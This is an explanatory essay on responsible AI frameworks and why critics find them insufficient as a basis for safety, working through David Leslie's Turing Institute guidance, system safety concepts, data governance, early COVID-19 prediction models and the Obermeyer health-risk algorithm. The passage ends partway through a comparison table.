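# Responsible AI Frameworks and Their Limits as a Basis for AI Safety

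## What responsible AI frameworks are, and the argument against relying on them for safety

Responsible AI is an approach to developing artificial intelligence (AI) in which an organisation commits to ethical principles, such as fairness, accountability and transparency, and documents how it followed them. Governments, companies and research institutes have published many frameworks based on such principles. Critics argue that these frameworks cannot serve as a basis for safety because they neither specify which events must not happen nor give engineers a way to prevent them.

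A principle is a general statement of what AI development should respect or achieve, such as "AI should be fair." A guideline is a document that sets out principles and recommends ways to follow them, such as checking the training data for underrepresented groups. A framework combines principles with processes and documents, so that a named person does the check at a set stage of the project and leaves a record. Issuers use these labels loosely, so a document's title doesn't reliably show how much procedure it contains. Australia's 2019 "Ethics Framework," for example, was a discussion paper.

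According to *Responsible AI Ecosystem*, a study from the British research programme BRAID, the term "responsible AI" emerged in 2017 as a label for work at AI companies and large consulting firms on making products meet social expectations. Safety was one of these expectations, along with fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy. Academics, policymakers and non-profit bodies already used terms such as "AI ethics" and "trustworthy AI" for related aims, and the distinctions between the terms soon blurred.

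### The 2019 survey of guidelines

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, mapped the documents that came out of this period. No database of AI ethics guidelines existed, so the three researchers, at ETH Zurich, built their own search protocol. They found 84 documents: 27 through four web pages that collect links to such texts, 28 through Google keyword searches, 17 through citations in the documents they had already found, and 12 through monitoring until 23 April 2019. Each document had to come from an institution, refer explicitly to AI or a related notion, express a moral preference for some course of action, and be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek.

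Of the 84 documents, 88 per cent appeared after 2016. Private companies issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and Britain together accounted for 34, while African and South American countries were represented only through international bodies. Three documents specifically addressed developers or designers, though many more addressed several audiences or the issuer's own staff.

One researcher then attached a label, or code, to each relevant passage in the texts. This produced 3,457 codes, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers sorted those into eleven categories.

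| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the terms counted under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, interpretability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | non-bias, non-discrimination, equality, redress |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | safety, security, harm, precaution, prevention |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability, acting with integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |
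| Beneficence | 41 | well-being, peace, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice, self-determination |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

No principle appeared in all 84 documents. The coders counted safety under non-maleficence, the duty not to do harm, rather than as a separate principle. A document that called only for "security" would count towards the 60 in that category, so at most 60 dealt with safety, and the figure doesn't measure how well they did so.

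Some of this vocabulary comes from the four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out for biomedical ethics in 1979: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. The survey may slightly overstate the influence of medicine, since Jobin and colleagues drew on the ethics literature when they named their categories. Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher of technology, has argued that principles alone cannot do for AI what they do for medicine.

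The documents' provisions on preventing harm bear most directly on the criticism. Many make general calls for safety and security, or declare that AI should never cause foreseeable or unintentional harm. When they are more specific, they mostly describe harm as discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily injury, though a few mention loss of skills, damage to infrastructure or psychological effects. The remedies include evaluations of data quality, security and privacy "by design", tests, monitoring and audits. Most of the documents also acknowledge that a technology can be used for harm as well as good, or imply that some damage is unavoidable, in which case developers should assess and reduce the risk and establish who is liable.

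The guidelines do address harm, but Jobin and colleagues see a weakness in how poorly their principles correspond to requirements that someone could act on. Some of the recommendations also conflict. Larger and more diverse datasets may reduce bias, but people who want more control over their data may not wish to appear in them. The surveyed guidelines also include demands to avoid harm whatever the benefits and to weigh risks against benefits, which are incompatible. A developer who accepts all eleven principles in good faith still has to decide which to prioritize when they conflict.

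The survey covers guidelines as they stood in 2019 and is weighted towards documents in English. It describes the guidelines as a group, so it cannot establish what any one of them contains.

### What a safety engineer would want written down

The criticism's standard comes from system safety, the branch of engineering that treats accidents as failures of control across people, organisations and technology. Its basic terms are easiest to understand using the example of a lift.

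An undesired outcome is an event or state that the system must not cause, stated precisely enough that people can tell whether it has occurred. Engineers in this field call it a loss. For the lift, one loss is a person falling into the shaft.

A hazard is a condition of the system that leads to the undesired outcome if the circumstances are bad enough. In a lift, a landing door standing open while the car is at another floor is a hazard. On most days nobody steps through, so there is no loss. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) takes this definition from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, and explains that it covers only states the system should never be in because designers can do something about those. The lift maker has a good deal of control over the door, but none over whether a tenant is looking at his phone.

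A safety constraint is a testable requirement that keeps a system out of a hazardous state. In an elevator, for example, no landing door may open unless the car is stopped behind it. An engineering method is a repeatable procedure that produces such a constraint, a means of enforcing it, or evidence that it holds. Engineers can derive the elevator constraint by checking which combinations of door and car positions are dangerous, and enforce it by fitting a lock that only the arriving car can release. An inspector can then gather evidence that it holds by trying each door while the car is at another floor.

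A failure mode is a particular way in which a component can go wrong, such as a latch wearing out. A worn latch can lead to the hazard, but so can a caretaker who opens the same door with a release key while every part works as intended. A principle for lifts might be "lifts should protect their passengers from harm". Nobody would disagree with this, but an inspector could not use it to fail a lift.

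The same vocabulary can be applied to AI, with more effort. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), named after a common measure of a model's accuracy, recounts a case that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues documented in 2019. An American healthcare model allocated extra care to high-risk patients, using each patient's past healthcare costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. According to Kroll and colleagues, the developers were explicitly concerned about bias, so they had the principle but still missed the hazard.

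The missing pieces could be as follows. The undesired outcome is that a patient loses a place in the care programme to a healthier one because less money was spent on the sicker patient's treatment. The hazard is ranking patients by cost in a population where cost does not reliably reflect illness. A constraint would require that patients with equal scores be equally ill, within a stated margin, whichever group they belong to. The evidence would come from comparing those patients' medical records. None of this needs new mathematics, but somebody has to choose the margin and the measure of illness, because the word "fairness" does not specify either.

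### The argument

In numbered form, the criticism of the guidelines runs:

1. The guidelines do not specify undesired outcomes.
2. They do not supply engineering methods for preventing undesired outcomes.
3. A basis for safety needs both.
4. So the guidelines are not a basis for safety.

The argument is easier to test on particular guidelines than on the whole genre. Two texts by David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, are good test cases. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) is a guide for the public sector, and *Tackling COVID-19 through responsible AI innovation* (2020) is an article that offers five steps towards responsible research in a pandemic.

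The four steps combine points from several critics. Kroll and colleagues come closest to making the whole argument, but they criticise documentation, auditing and benchmarking practices in general. They cite Leslie's 2020 article only as a reference on the harms of surveillance. Dobbe contributes the standard from system safety. The rest comes from McGregor and Hostetler's *Data-Centric Governance* (2023); *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper from CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University; and *systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

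The CASMI white paper makes the complaint about undesired outcomes most plainly. It says that developers seldom have safety frameworks that would help them avoid even common types of harm, and it recommends compiling an extensive, concrete set of the harms AI systems may cause for developers to use as they build. It also concedes that these frameworks would only keep developers from repeating mistakes and would not prevent new kinds of harmful system. A lift maker knows what a lift is for and can list most of the ways it can kill people, but someone writing a general guideline has not seen the systems that readers will build next year. Any list of outcomes in the guideline will therefore be incomplete.

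A defender can therefore reply, reasonably, that naming outcomes is the project team's job. The question is then whether the guideline requires the team to name them, and in terms precise enough to check. Leslie's 2020 article cites the Obermeyer case, so it would be unfair to accuse him of ignoring bad outcomes. The dispute is over whether anything in his procedure would have caught the problem in that case.

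McGregor and Hostetler argue that AI governance consists mainly of manual review and documentation. People consult stakeholders and assess compliance, but the deployed system, they say, runs at a scale and speed that no reviewer can match. They propose turning each requirement into a dataset and an automatic evaluation that the developer runs throughout the life of the product. They illustrate this with two fictitious companies that both adopt "fairness across demographic groups" as a requirement. One defines fairness as statistically equivalent error rates across the relevant groups, builds test data divided by group, and checks the model against them before release. The other confirms only that the model takes no sensitive attributes as inputs. It therefore cannot detect that users' location, which the model does take, correlates with those attributes, and it ships a discriminatory product.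 The example shows how this failure can happen, but because the companies are fictitious, it is not evidence of how often it does.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) treats the guidelines of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI as an account of what a trustworthy system needs, and formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a specification) as a popular way to achieve it. On this view, guidelines can leave out methods without being defective, because supplying methods is a separate job. But a proof needs an exact specification, and the European safety requirement, as the paper summarises it, is that systems be resilient, secure and reliable, with fallback mechanisms for unexpected situations. Most of the work is in turning that requirement into something provable, and neither guideline writers nor formal methods researchers have clearly taken it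 on.

The critics also disagree about which methods are missing. McGregor and Hostetler hold that a system must be governed with data to be governed at all. Kroll and colleagues consider treating benchmarks as safety one of the field's mistakes, because a benchmark measures the model, which is only one component, while accidents arise from interactions among components, people and incentives. They also ask what use a voluntary test is if leadership routinely ships products that fail it. If they are right, a guideline could include engineering methods in the narrow sense and still omit much of what keeps people safe. The third step of the argument would then require too little of a guideline.

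Others think the requirement sets the bar too high. The LessWrong post defends it by comparison with verifying a metal rod, which means checking the rod against limits on load, temperature and time. Without such limits, a rod can neither pass nor fail. The author finds nothing comparable for language models and concludes that claims about their safety are confused. Several commenters objected. One pointed out that a rod is equally strong whether or not a standard for it exists, and another that people recognise some dangers without a written definition and can look for them. The author conceded that the wording was flawed but maintained that, although a thing may be safe without anyone having specified anything, a person who claims it is safe should be able to state what would count against the claim. That seems right, and it usefully narrows the third step. Specified outcomes are needed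 to justify claims of safety, which developers, regulators and customers have to rely on.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) raises a different doubt. It finds that requiring AI safety to be continuous with safety engineering excludes projects that a broader conception, centred on preventing or reducing harm from AI, would include. A guideline might reduce harm without resembling engineering, for example by persuading a public body not to build a system. The third step holds if "basis" means the grounds for claiming that a given system is safe, but not if it means anything that makes AI less harmful.

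Much of the disagreement is over the word "sufficient". Read strictly, the conclusion is that following the guidelines is not sufficient grounds for calling a system safe, and even readers sympathetic to the guidelines may agree. Critics sometimes go further and claim that the guidelines contribute nothing, which the premises do not support. Kroll and colleagues do not make this claim. They regard documentation as a necessary part of a working safety process, useful when people in the organisation reason and make decisions with it, and warn that large amounts of irrelevant or incorrect documentation can be worse than none.

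## What David Leslie's guidelines tell a project team to do

Leslie's 2019 guide is a manual for British civil servants who lead AI projects, with values to discuss, assessments to complete and records to keep. His 2020 article is an argument addressed to data scientists and AI researchers working urgently on COVID-19. It reuses the guide's values but contains no assessment for a team to complete, so a criticism of one text may not apply to the other.

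### The three layers of the 2019 guide

Leslie's guide consists of values, principles and a governance framework that assigns the work. He expects a team to match its effort to the stakes. A spam filter raises fewer ethical problems than a model that looks for cancer in blood samples, though even a harmless project uses money and staff that could have gone to something else.

The guidelines' four values are called the SUM Values because they "support, underwrite and motivate" responsible work. Respect concerns the dignity of individuals and their freedom to make informed decisions about their own lives. Connect covers human relationships and the inclusion of many voices in a project. Care, the value closest to safety, means doing no harm with the technology, reducing the risk of misuse, and prioritizing people's mental and physical integrity. Protect covers equal treatment, the public interest,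 and effects on future generations and the biosphere.

Leslie drew these values from bioethics and human rights, and a team uses them to judge whether its project is ethically permissible. He says they supply "well-defined criteria" for that judgement, which overstates their precision. "Do no harm" leaves open what counts as harm, and when two values conflict, he advises the team to discuss how to weigh them.

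The FAST Track Principles (fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency) apply more directly to building a system. Leslie adds them because we cannot hold software responsible, as we do people, when it does things that require intelligence, so the people who build and use it have to answer for it.

Accountability and transparency are the two procedural principles in FAST. Accountability requires that a named person be answerable at every stage and that the team keep records an auditor can use to trace what happened. For transparency, the team must be able to justify how it built the system and explain in everyday language why the system produced a particular result.

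Fairness and sustainability are qualities that the system itself should have. The minimum standard for fairness, which Leslie calls "discriminatory non-harm", applies to the data, the model's design, its outcomes and how staff use it. The team chooses which formal definition of a fair outcome to adopt. Sustainability covers the system's long-term effects on individuals and society, and its safety, which Leslie divides into accuracy, reliability, security and robustness.

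Leslie tells teams whose models process social or demographic data to avoid models too complex for a person to check for discriminatory inferences, and to choose more interpretable ones. A reviewer could use that rule to reject a design, but would still have to decide how much interpretability is enough.

The process-based governance framework turns all this into tasks. For each governance action, the team writes down who is involved, which stage of the project it belongs to, when follow-up is due and how to log it. Leslie fits the framework to CRISP-DM, a standard sequence of steps for data-mining projects, and says it also works with similar sequences. The records go into a process log, a single digital file that also holds the technical history of training and testing. The team can show different parts of the log to different people, giving affected citizens a plain explanation while keeping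 confidential material private.

The log also draws on several other documents. The team keeps a Dataset Factsheet on where its data came from and how staff handled it, and publishes a Fairness Position Statement that explains its chosen fairness criteria in non-technical terms. At each stage, the team assesses itself for bias by identifying which aspects of fairness apply, looking for ways the project could fall short, and correcting what it finds. It also keeps a running self-assessment of how its practices compare with the four safety objectives. The people who build the system therefore do most of the assessment, although Leslie also wants peers and overseers to be able to probe how the system operates.

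### One project through the Stakeholder Impact Assessment

The Stakeholder Impact Assessment is the part of the guide that most directly requires a team to think about harm. Suppose a hospital trust in Britain's National Health Service wants a tool to select patients for extra care, a job that the American model in the Obermeyer case did badly. Leslie would have the trust's team carry out the assessment at three points, timed by the alpha and beta stages of a British government digital project. A team works out what to build in alpha, and people begin to use it in beta.

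During the alpha phase, before there is a model, the team answers a list of general questions. It identifies the people the project will affect and which of them are most vulnerable. It considers autonomy, privacy, equal treatment and social cohesion, and answers the question "How might it do harm to their physical or mental integrity?" It also has to state what the system will optimise for and whether this is "a fair, reasonable, and widely acceptable definition".

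That last question covers the choice that went wrong in the American case. A team that planned to use past healthcare costs as a stand-in for illness would have to write this down and defend it before building anything. Leslie explains in the 2020 article that disadvantaged patients have more trouble getting care and may trust medical services less, which keeps their costs down. The team would probably drop the measure if one of its members knew this. Otherwise, it could sincerely answer that costs are a reasonable measure, and that defence might succeed because the form requires a justification but not a comparison of costs with medical records.

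Next, the team writes its own questions about the particular sector and use, and records how it is addressing them. For the hospital tool, the team could write "a sicker patient loses a place to a healthier one" here, but the form doesn't require it to be that specific. By the end of alpha, the team should have dated answers to the general questions and a list of its own concerns with a response to each. If it expects significant ethical or social effects, it must also open the assessment to public comment.

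The team returns to the assessment after training and testing the model but before launching it. It checks whether "the trained model's actual objective, design, and testing results" still match its original conclusions, and whether new concerns have come up. It logs any changes, publishes the assessment, and sets dates for a public consultation and a later reassessment. This check has a weakness for the hospital because it compares the model with the team's own earlier judgement. If the team accepted costs as a measure of illness during alpha, a model that predicts costs accurately will look consistent with the plan. Publication gives a doctor or patient group outside the team a chance to notice the mistake.

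Once the system is live, the team compares the assessment with what has happened, using performance evidence, monitoring data and comments from staff and the public. It asks whether the system has had "unintended harmful consequences" and whether the model needs retraining because the population has changed. The team consults the public before the review, then records what it will do about any problems and sets the date of the next review. By this time the hospital has records of how ill the selected and rejected patients were, so it could find the disparity that Obermeyer and colleagues found. Leslie lets the team decide how often to review the system, in proportion to its possible impact.

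The model form has spaces for dates, answers and remedies, but none for a decision to proceed, redesign or stop. This is odd because Leslie says the first assessment is meant to determine whether the project is permissible. Only one of the five purposes he gives for the exercise is to reveal unseen risks. The others are to build public confidence, strengthen accountability, support well-informed decisions and demonstrate due diligence. An assessment could miss every serious risk and still appear to achieve some of these other purposes.

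### The dangers named in the 2020 article

Leslie opens the article with the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in a 1955 essay whether humanity could survive technology. Von Neumann feared that technical power was growing faster than the ethical and political understanding needed to control it, and saw dangers ranging from geoengineering to nuclear war. Leslie applies this worry to AI, warning that a geopolitical race for supremacy in the technology may soon endanger "the future of life itself". His concerns extend beyond bias and privacy to cyberattacks on infrastructure, biological warfare made easier by algorithms, arms races in human enhancement, nuclear terrorism and the spread of lethal autonomous weapons.

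Leslie bases his discussion of more immediate problems on a review by Wynants and colleagues of 31 COVID-19 prediction models from 27 early studies. The reviewers judged the models to be at high risk of statistical bias, mostly because researchers had chosen unrepresentative comparison patients, left out patients whose outcome was still unknown when the study ended, or fitted their models too closely to small samples. In the diagnostic studies of CT scans, researchers also did not clearly explain how they had prepared the images. Leslie draws three dangers from these findings: discrimination against groups poorly represented in the data, unreliable results from poor or scarce data, and opacity in both the research and the models. He argues that the pandemic made all three worse because doctors under pressure might adopt a model before anyone had validated it.

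Surveillance is the other main danger, and Leslie criticises both centralised systems and fully automated ones. In China, a person's health code could turn from green to red without explanation, barring them from shops and public transport. European and American developers reacted to such centralised systems by designing phone apps that would trace contacts over Bluetooth with no human involved. But Bluetooth signals pass through windows and thin walls, so an app may record a contact between people who were never in the same room, with no contact tracer to correct the error or explain the alert. Leslie prefers Singapore's approach, in which an opt-in app helps human tracers.

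A false contact recorded through a wall, which could send a healthy person into quarantine, is close to what safety engineers call a hazard. Leslie is this specific when he discusses one kind of system, but his general advice to researchers is much less so.

### The five steps

Leslie gives no test for whether a team has completed any of his five steps. He cites outside standards that could serve as tests for some steps, but other steps would give an outsider little to check.

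Step I is to practise open science and share data responsibly. Leslie asks researchers to open their models and methods to criticism and to share data in ways that protect the people described. He endorses a 2015 World Health Organization statement that researchers in a public health emergency have a moral obligation to share preliminary results once they have checked the quality, and that funders share this obligation. He also asks scientists in rich countries to form fairer partnerships with those in poorer ones, who may build a valuable dataset only for their country to be excluded from the expensive treatments developed from it. A team has done its part if other researchers can find and reuse the data and reproduce the results without being able to identify the patients. Leslie limits openness for reasons of privacy, security and fairness, but he does not discuss whether published biomedical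 work could help someone make a weapon, even though his introduction mentions biological warfare.

Step II is to "CARE and Act". The framework comes from responsible research and innovation, a school of thought that treats research as a social activity and expects researchers to examine its values and consequences as they go. Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council had already published a version with the initials AREA, for anticipate, reflect, engage and act. Leslie adds context at the front:

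- Consider context: look at the norms, interests and circumstances around the project, including the field in which people will use the results.
- Anticipate impacts: describe the effects that might follow, whether or not anyone intends them.
- Reflect on purposes: examine the goals and assumptions behind the work, and what remains unknown.
- Engage inclusively: open these matters to debate with other people.
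- Act responsibly: let the answers change the direction of the research.

Leslie says researchers working on the pandemic should consider that the disease hurts already disadvantaged people most, that emergency powers can do lasting harm to civil liberties, and that frightened patients and exhausted doctors may be unable to give or obtain proper consent.

This step is the hardest of the five to verify. Leslie says anticipation "does not seek to predict", so a team cannot fail by missing a harm. Minutes of a discussion would be evidence that people had anticipated and reflected, and a changed design would be evidence that they had acted. A footnote mentions a more demanding option, assurance cases, which are structured arguments in which developers use evidence to support a claim about a system, such as that it is safe. Leslie says that his approach has been developed in this direction for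 safety-critical technology, and he lists standards and notations for it, but the step does not require a researcher to produce an assurance case.

In Step III, a project adopts ethical principles so that the people involved have a common vocabulary for discussing their disagreements. The SUM Values reappear here almost unchanged. Leslie accepts that no list of values has everyone's agreement, so he starts from problems that AI is known to pose and offers the values as a basis for discussion among the team and the people the project affects. He says that no formula will settle a conflict between values such as privacy and public health. A team could show that it had agreed on its values at the outset and had listened to the people affected.

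Leslie sets a firmer limit by requiring projects to comply with human rights agreements and data protection law. He also refers them to the Siracusa Principles of 1985, which cover when a state may restrict rights in an emergency. Under these principles, a restriction must be a last resort, used only when no less intrusive way of reaching the same end is left, and the builders of a tracking app could fail that test.

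Step IV, which aims to earn public trust through transparency, accountability and consent, is the easiest to check. Leslie asks researchers to document prediction models according to TRIPOD, a reporting guideline for medical research, and to prefer interpretable models when the data are structured and meaningful. He also asks for independent advisory groups that include outsiders, and for non-technical public summaries of the work and its safety measures. A reviewer can see whether a report follows TRIPOD or whether an advisory group exists. Following these recommendations would make real progress on the failings that Wynants and colleagues found, though a well-documented model may still be bad.

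In Step V, Leslie calls on policymakers and public health officials, as well as developers, to pursue equitable innovation that protects the vulnerable. He wants them to check COVID-19 datasets for missing groups and to work with people whom digital tools may leave out, such as those without smartphones. Some of this is easy to confirm, such as whether a contact-tracing service provides for people without phones. But Leslie also warns against treating fairness as something engineers can add through technical adjustment, and he wants teams to begin with the social and economic conditions that produce injustice. A research group can take those conditions into account but could hardly claim to have dealt with them.

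Leslie mentions catastrophic risks, including weapons and attacks, in the introduction, but offers no procedure aimed at them in the five steps, apart from the general instruction under Care to minimise misuse. This omission is understandable in advice for people building diagnostic tools and tracing apps.

### The Turing workbooks and the guidance's official standing

The Turing Institute revised the 2019 guide between 2021 and 2023 and turned it into a training course of eight workbooks for civil servants. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) introduces the series. It keeps the SUM Values and the process log, adopts CARE and Act from the 2020 article, and replaces FAST with six SSAFE-D principles, each tied to one or more governance actions.

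| SSAFE-D principle | Place in the 2019 guide | What the team now does |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | A FAST principle | Stakeholder Engagement Process and Stakeholder Impact Assessment |
| Safety | Part of sustainability | Safety self-assessment and risk management |
| Accountability | A FAST principle | Process-based governance log |
| Fairness | A FAST principle | Bias self-assessment, bias risk management and Fairness Position Statement |
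| Explainability | Part of transparency | Explainability assurance management |
| Data stewardship | Spread across fairness and accountability | Data Factsheet |

The current guidelines give safety its own principle and workbook. They also explicitly require the team's self-assessment to document potential safety risks and what the team did about each one. The 2019 self-assessment mainly compared practices with general objectives. Under CARE and Act, teams must now reflect on their own social position and their power over the people they affect, and "act responsibly" has become "act transparently and responsibly".

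*AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) adds steps before the impact assessment. The team writes a Project Summary Report, which describes the planned system, identifies the people it may affect and their vulnerabilities, and sets out how the team will involve them. Team members also consider how their own backgrounds might limit what they notice. For the hospital tool, they might realize that none of them knows why some patients avoid doctors.

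The same workbook links each SUM Value to a danger: Respect to loss of autonomy, Connect to loss of human connection, Care to poor-quality or hazardous outcomes, and Protect to bias and discrimination. Leslie and colleagues call these dangers "hazards", but they are broad types of harm rather than conditions of a particular system, so an engineer would need to break them down much further. One new example, listed under hazardous outcomes, is the misuse of a powerful "frontier" model to create bioweapons, cybersecurity threats or large-scale disinformation.

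*AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) revises the impact assessment. The three points are now design, development and deployment, and the template's first question is whether an AI system is the right solution, given the existing technology, the users' needs, the available data and the nature of the policy problem. A public body that answered honestly might decide not to build one. The revision looks weaker on public scrutiny. The 2019 guide told teams to publish the assessment before launch, but in the workbook's description of the pre-launch check, they only log it, revisit their plans for involving stakeholders and set a date for reassessment.

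Leslie and colleagues describe the 2019 guide as the UK government's official public sector guidance on AI ethics and safety. The Turing Institute produced it with the Office for Artificial Intelligence and the Government Digital Service. In 2021 the National AI Strategy made updating and expanding the guide a "key action", and the Office for Artificial Intelligence helped to fund the resulting workbooks. The 2020 article has no comparable official status, although Leslie reports in it that the SUM Values had also become the basis for the stakeholder analysis in a National Health Service code of conduct for data-driven technology.

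Official guidance does not by itself create a legal duty. Leslie and colleagues say that data protection and equality impact assessments are obligatory and that the Stakeholder Impact Assessment does not replace them, which implies that a team could skip the Stakeholder Impact Assessment without breaking the law. Leslie noted in 2019 that fairness, accountability and transparency are also principles of data protection law, so they bind any project that processes personal data. He did not include sustainability, the FAST principle that covered safety, among those legal principles.

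## What data governance can and cannot prevent

Data governance is the set of rules, roles and records that determine how an organisation collects, checks, shares and uses its data. It is the part of responsible AI that looks most like engineering, because someone can examine a dataset and find it unfit for its purpose. Two medical cases that Leslie discusses in his 2020 article are a good test of how much harm such checks can prevent. In one, researchers built prediction models on poor data, and in the other, developers used accurate data to predict the wrong thing.

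### What data governance asks for

*Data governance* (Janssen, Brous and colleagues, 2020) deals mainly with public bodies that use algorithms for decisions such as school admissions. These systems combine data from many departments and outside organisations, so an error in one register can spread to others. When a decision goes wrong, the data supplier can say that no data are perfect, and the operator can blame the supplier. The paper therefore proposes giving each source a data steward who is responsible for its quality. A department that finds a mistake would report it to the steward and wait for a reply before using the record. Departments would also share as little data as possible. For example, an office checking whether a woman may vote would learn whether she has turned 18, but not her age.

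They define data governance broadly, to include algorithms as well as data. Under their 13 principles, organisations should evaluate data for quality and bias, investigate whenever the pattern of an algorithm's outcomes changes, and consider rewarding people who report errors. They also want audits of the outputs, a right of appeal for the people affected, and access for selected outside experts to inspect the data and the algorithm. They set no level of error or bias at which a dataset fails, and they did not test the framework on a working system. They concede that there are hardly any good examples of its adoption.

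Leslie's 2019 guide is narrower and easier to apply to a single project. It gives five criteria for data:

- Representativeness: the sample matches the population on which staff will use the system, without leaving out or overcounting disadvantaged groups.
- Sufficiency: there are enough data, in enough detail, for the purpose.
- Source integrity: the sources and measurements are reliable and impartial, so that a model does not learn past prejudice as if it were fact. A check here might also expose data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data.
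- Timeliness: the data are recent enough to describe the population as it is now.
- Relevance: people who know the field have helped to choose measurements that suit the goal.

The Dataset Factsheet, the team's record of its data, also includes the team's conclusion about each criterion. The team opens it in the alpha phase, keeps it up to date, and notes any unforeseen problems. An auditor could learn from the factsheet who decided that a sample was large enough, and why. But the guide sets no minimum sample size or maximum error rate that the team would have to meet.

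Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act turns similar criteria into legal duties for developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Training and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, given the system's purpose. Developers must examine the data for biases that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and take steps to correct them. They must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure.

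These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

### The early COVID-19 models

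For *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19 infection*, Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) searched medical databases and preprint servers in March 2020 for COVID-19 prediction models. They screened 2,696 titles and found the 27 studies and 31 models that Leslie discusses. Eighteen models diagnosed the infection, 13 of them from CT scans, and ten predicted how a patient would fare. The other three estimated the risk that a member of the general public would be hospitalized with COVID-19 pneumonia.

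The models' published results looked excellent, with C index scores from 0.81 to more than 0.99 for diagnosis and from 0.85 to 0.98 for prognosis. The C index is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a model that perfectly separates patients who have the outcome from those who do not.

At least two reviewers then examined each study with PROBAST, a standard tool for judging whether a prediction model's results are likely to be biased. It covers the choice of patients, the information used to make the prediction, the measurement of the outcome, and the analysis. The reviewers found a high risk of bias in all 31 models, which means the models would probably perform worse in practice than their developers reported. In 11 of the 27 studies, the patients probably did not represent the people on whom doctors would use the model, and eight more studies described their patients too poorly to judge.

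Leaving out patients who were still ill when the study ended could badly distort the results. Suppose a hospital has admitted 100 patients: 10 have died, 30 have recovered and 60 are still ill. A researcher who drops the 60 gets a death rate of 10 in 40, or 25 per cent. If five of the 60 later die, the true rate is 15 per cent. In the six studies that built models to predict death, the death rate ranged from 8 to 59 per cent, and Wynants and colleagues attribute part of that spread to such exclusions.

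Applying Leslie's criteria would have exposed most of these problems. A team checking for representativeness would have asked why the 60 patients were missing, and a check for sufficiency would have identified the small samples. The models for the general public used American insurance claims from 2015 and 2016, which included no COVID-19 patients, so their developers predicted admissions for illnesses such as influenza and other pneumonia instead. That was an understandable stopgap in March 2020, but the developers would have had to record it in a factsheet under timeliness and relevance.

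Data checks can therefore find faults quickly. The reviewers first searched the databases on 13 March, and the *BMJ* accepted their paper on 31 March. They found the faults mostly from the researchers' own publications. However, they rated the risk of misleading results and did not follow patients to see whether a model had harmed anyone.

The problem persisted after this warning. In a later update, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) extended the search to July 2020 and found 232 models in 169 studies. They rated every model at high or unclear risk of bias and considered only two promising. Researchers had plotted predicted against observed risks in an independent set of patients for only 11 of the 232. Yet developers had already released 72 of the models in a form that doctors could use, such as a web calculator. Wynants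 and colleagues advised against routine use until someone, ideally an independent team, had validated the models on new patients.

### The health-risk tool

The American tool that underestimated how ill Black patients were is a harder case for data governance. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital used a commercial algorithm to give each patient a risk score. The system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for a programme of extra care, and prompted doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

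Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs and scores as well as the patients' later health records, which outsiders can rarely get for a commercial product. They tested whether a given score meant the same thing for both groups:

E[Y | R, White] = E[Y | R, Black]

Here R is the risk score, Y is a later outcome and E is its average. If the equation holds, White and Black patients with the same score have the same outcome on average. Whether it held depended entirely on which outcome was used for Y.

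The equation roughly held when Y was cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But it failed badly when Y was illness. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

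Both results were possible because the algorithm predicted cost, and Black patients cost about $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. To estimate the effect on the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the proportion of Black patients among those automatically identified for the programme from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

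The algorithm didn't use race as an input, so removing sensitive attributes from the data would have achieved nothing. Doctors' judgement didn't help much either. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black, against 18.3 per cent in a simulation that chose patients at random from those with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent.

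Leslie's five criteria do much less here than they do for the COVID-19 models:

| Criterion | Early COVID-19 models | Health-risk tool |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | Catches unsuitable comparison patients and the omission of people still ill | Finds little, since the data included Black patients |
| Sufficiency | Catches the small samples | Finds little, since insurers hold data on millions of patients |
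| Source integrity | Raises questions about CT images whose preparation nobody had explained | Finds little, since the cost records were accurate as records of cost |
| Timeliness | Catches the insurance claims from 2015 and 2016 | Finds little, since the tool used claims from the previous year |
| Relevance | Catches the use of other illnesses in place of COVID-19 | Could catch the fault, if someone knew that cost understates some patients' illness |

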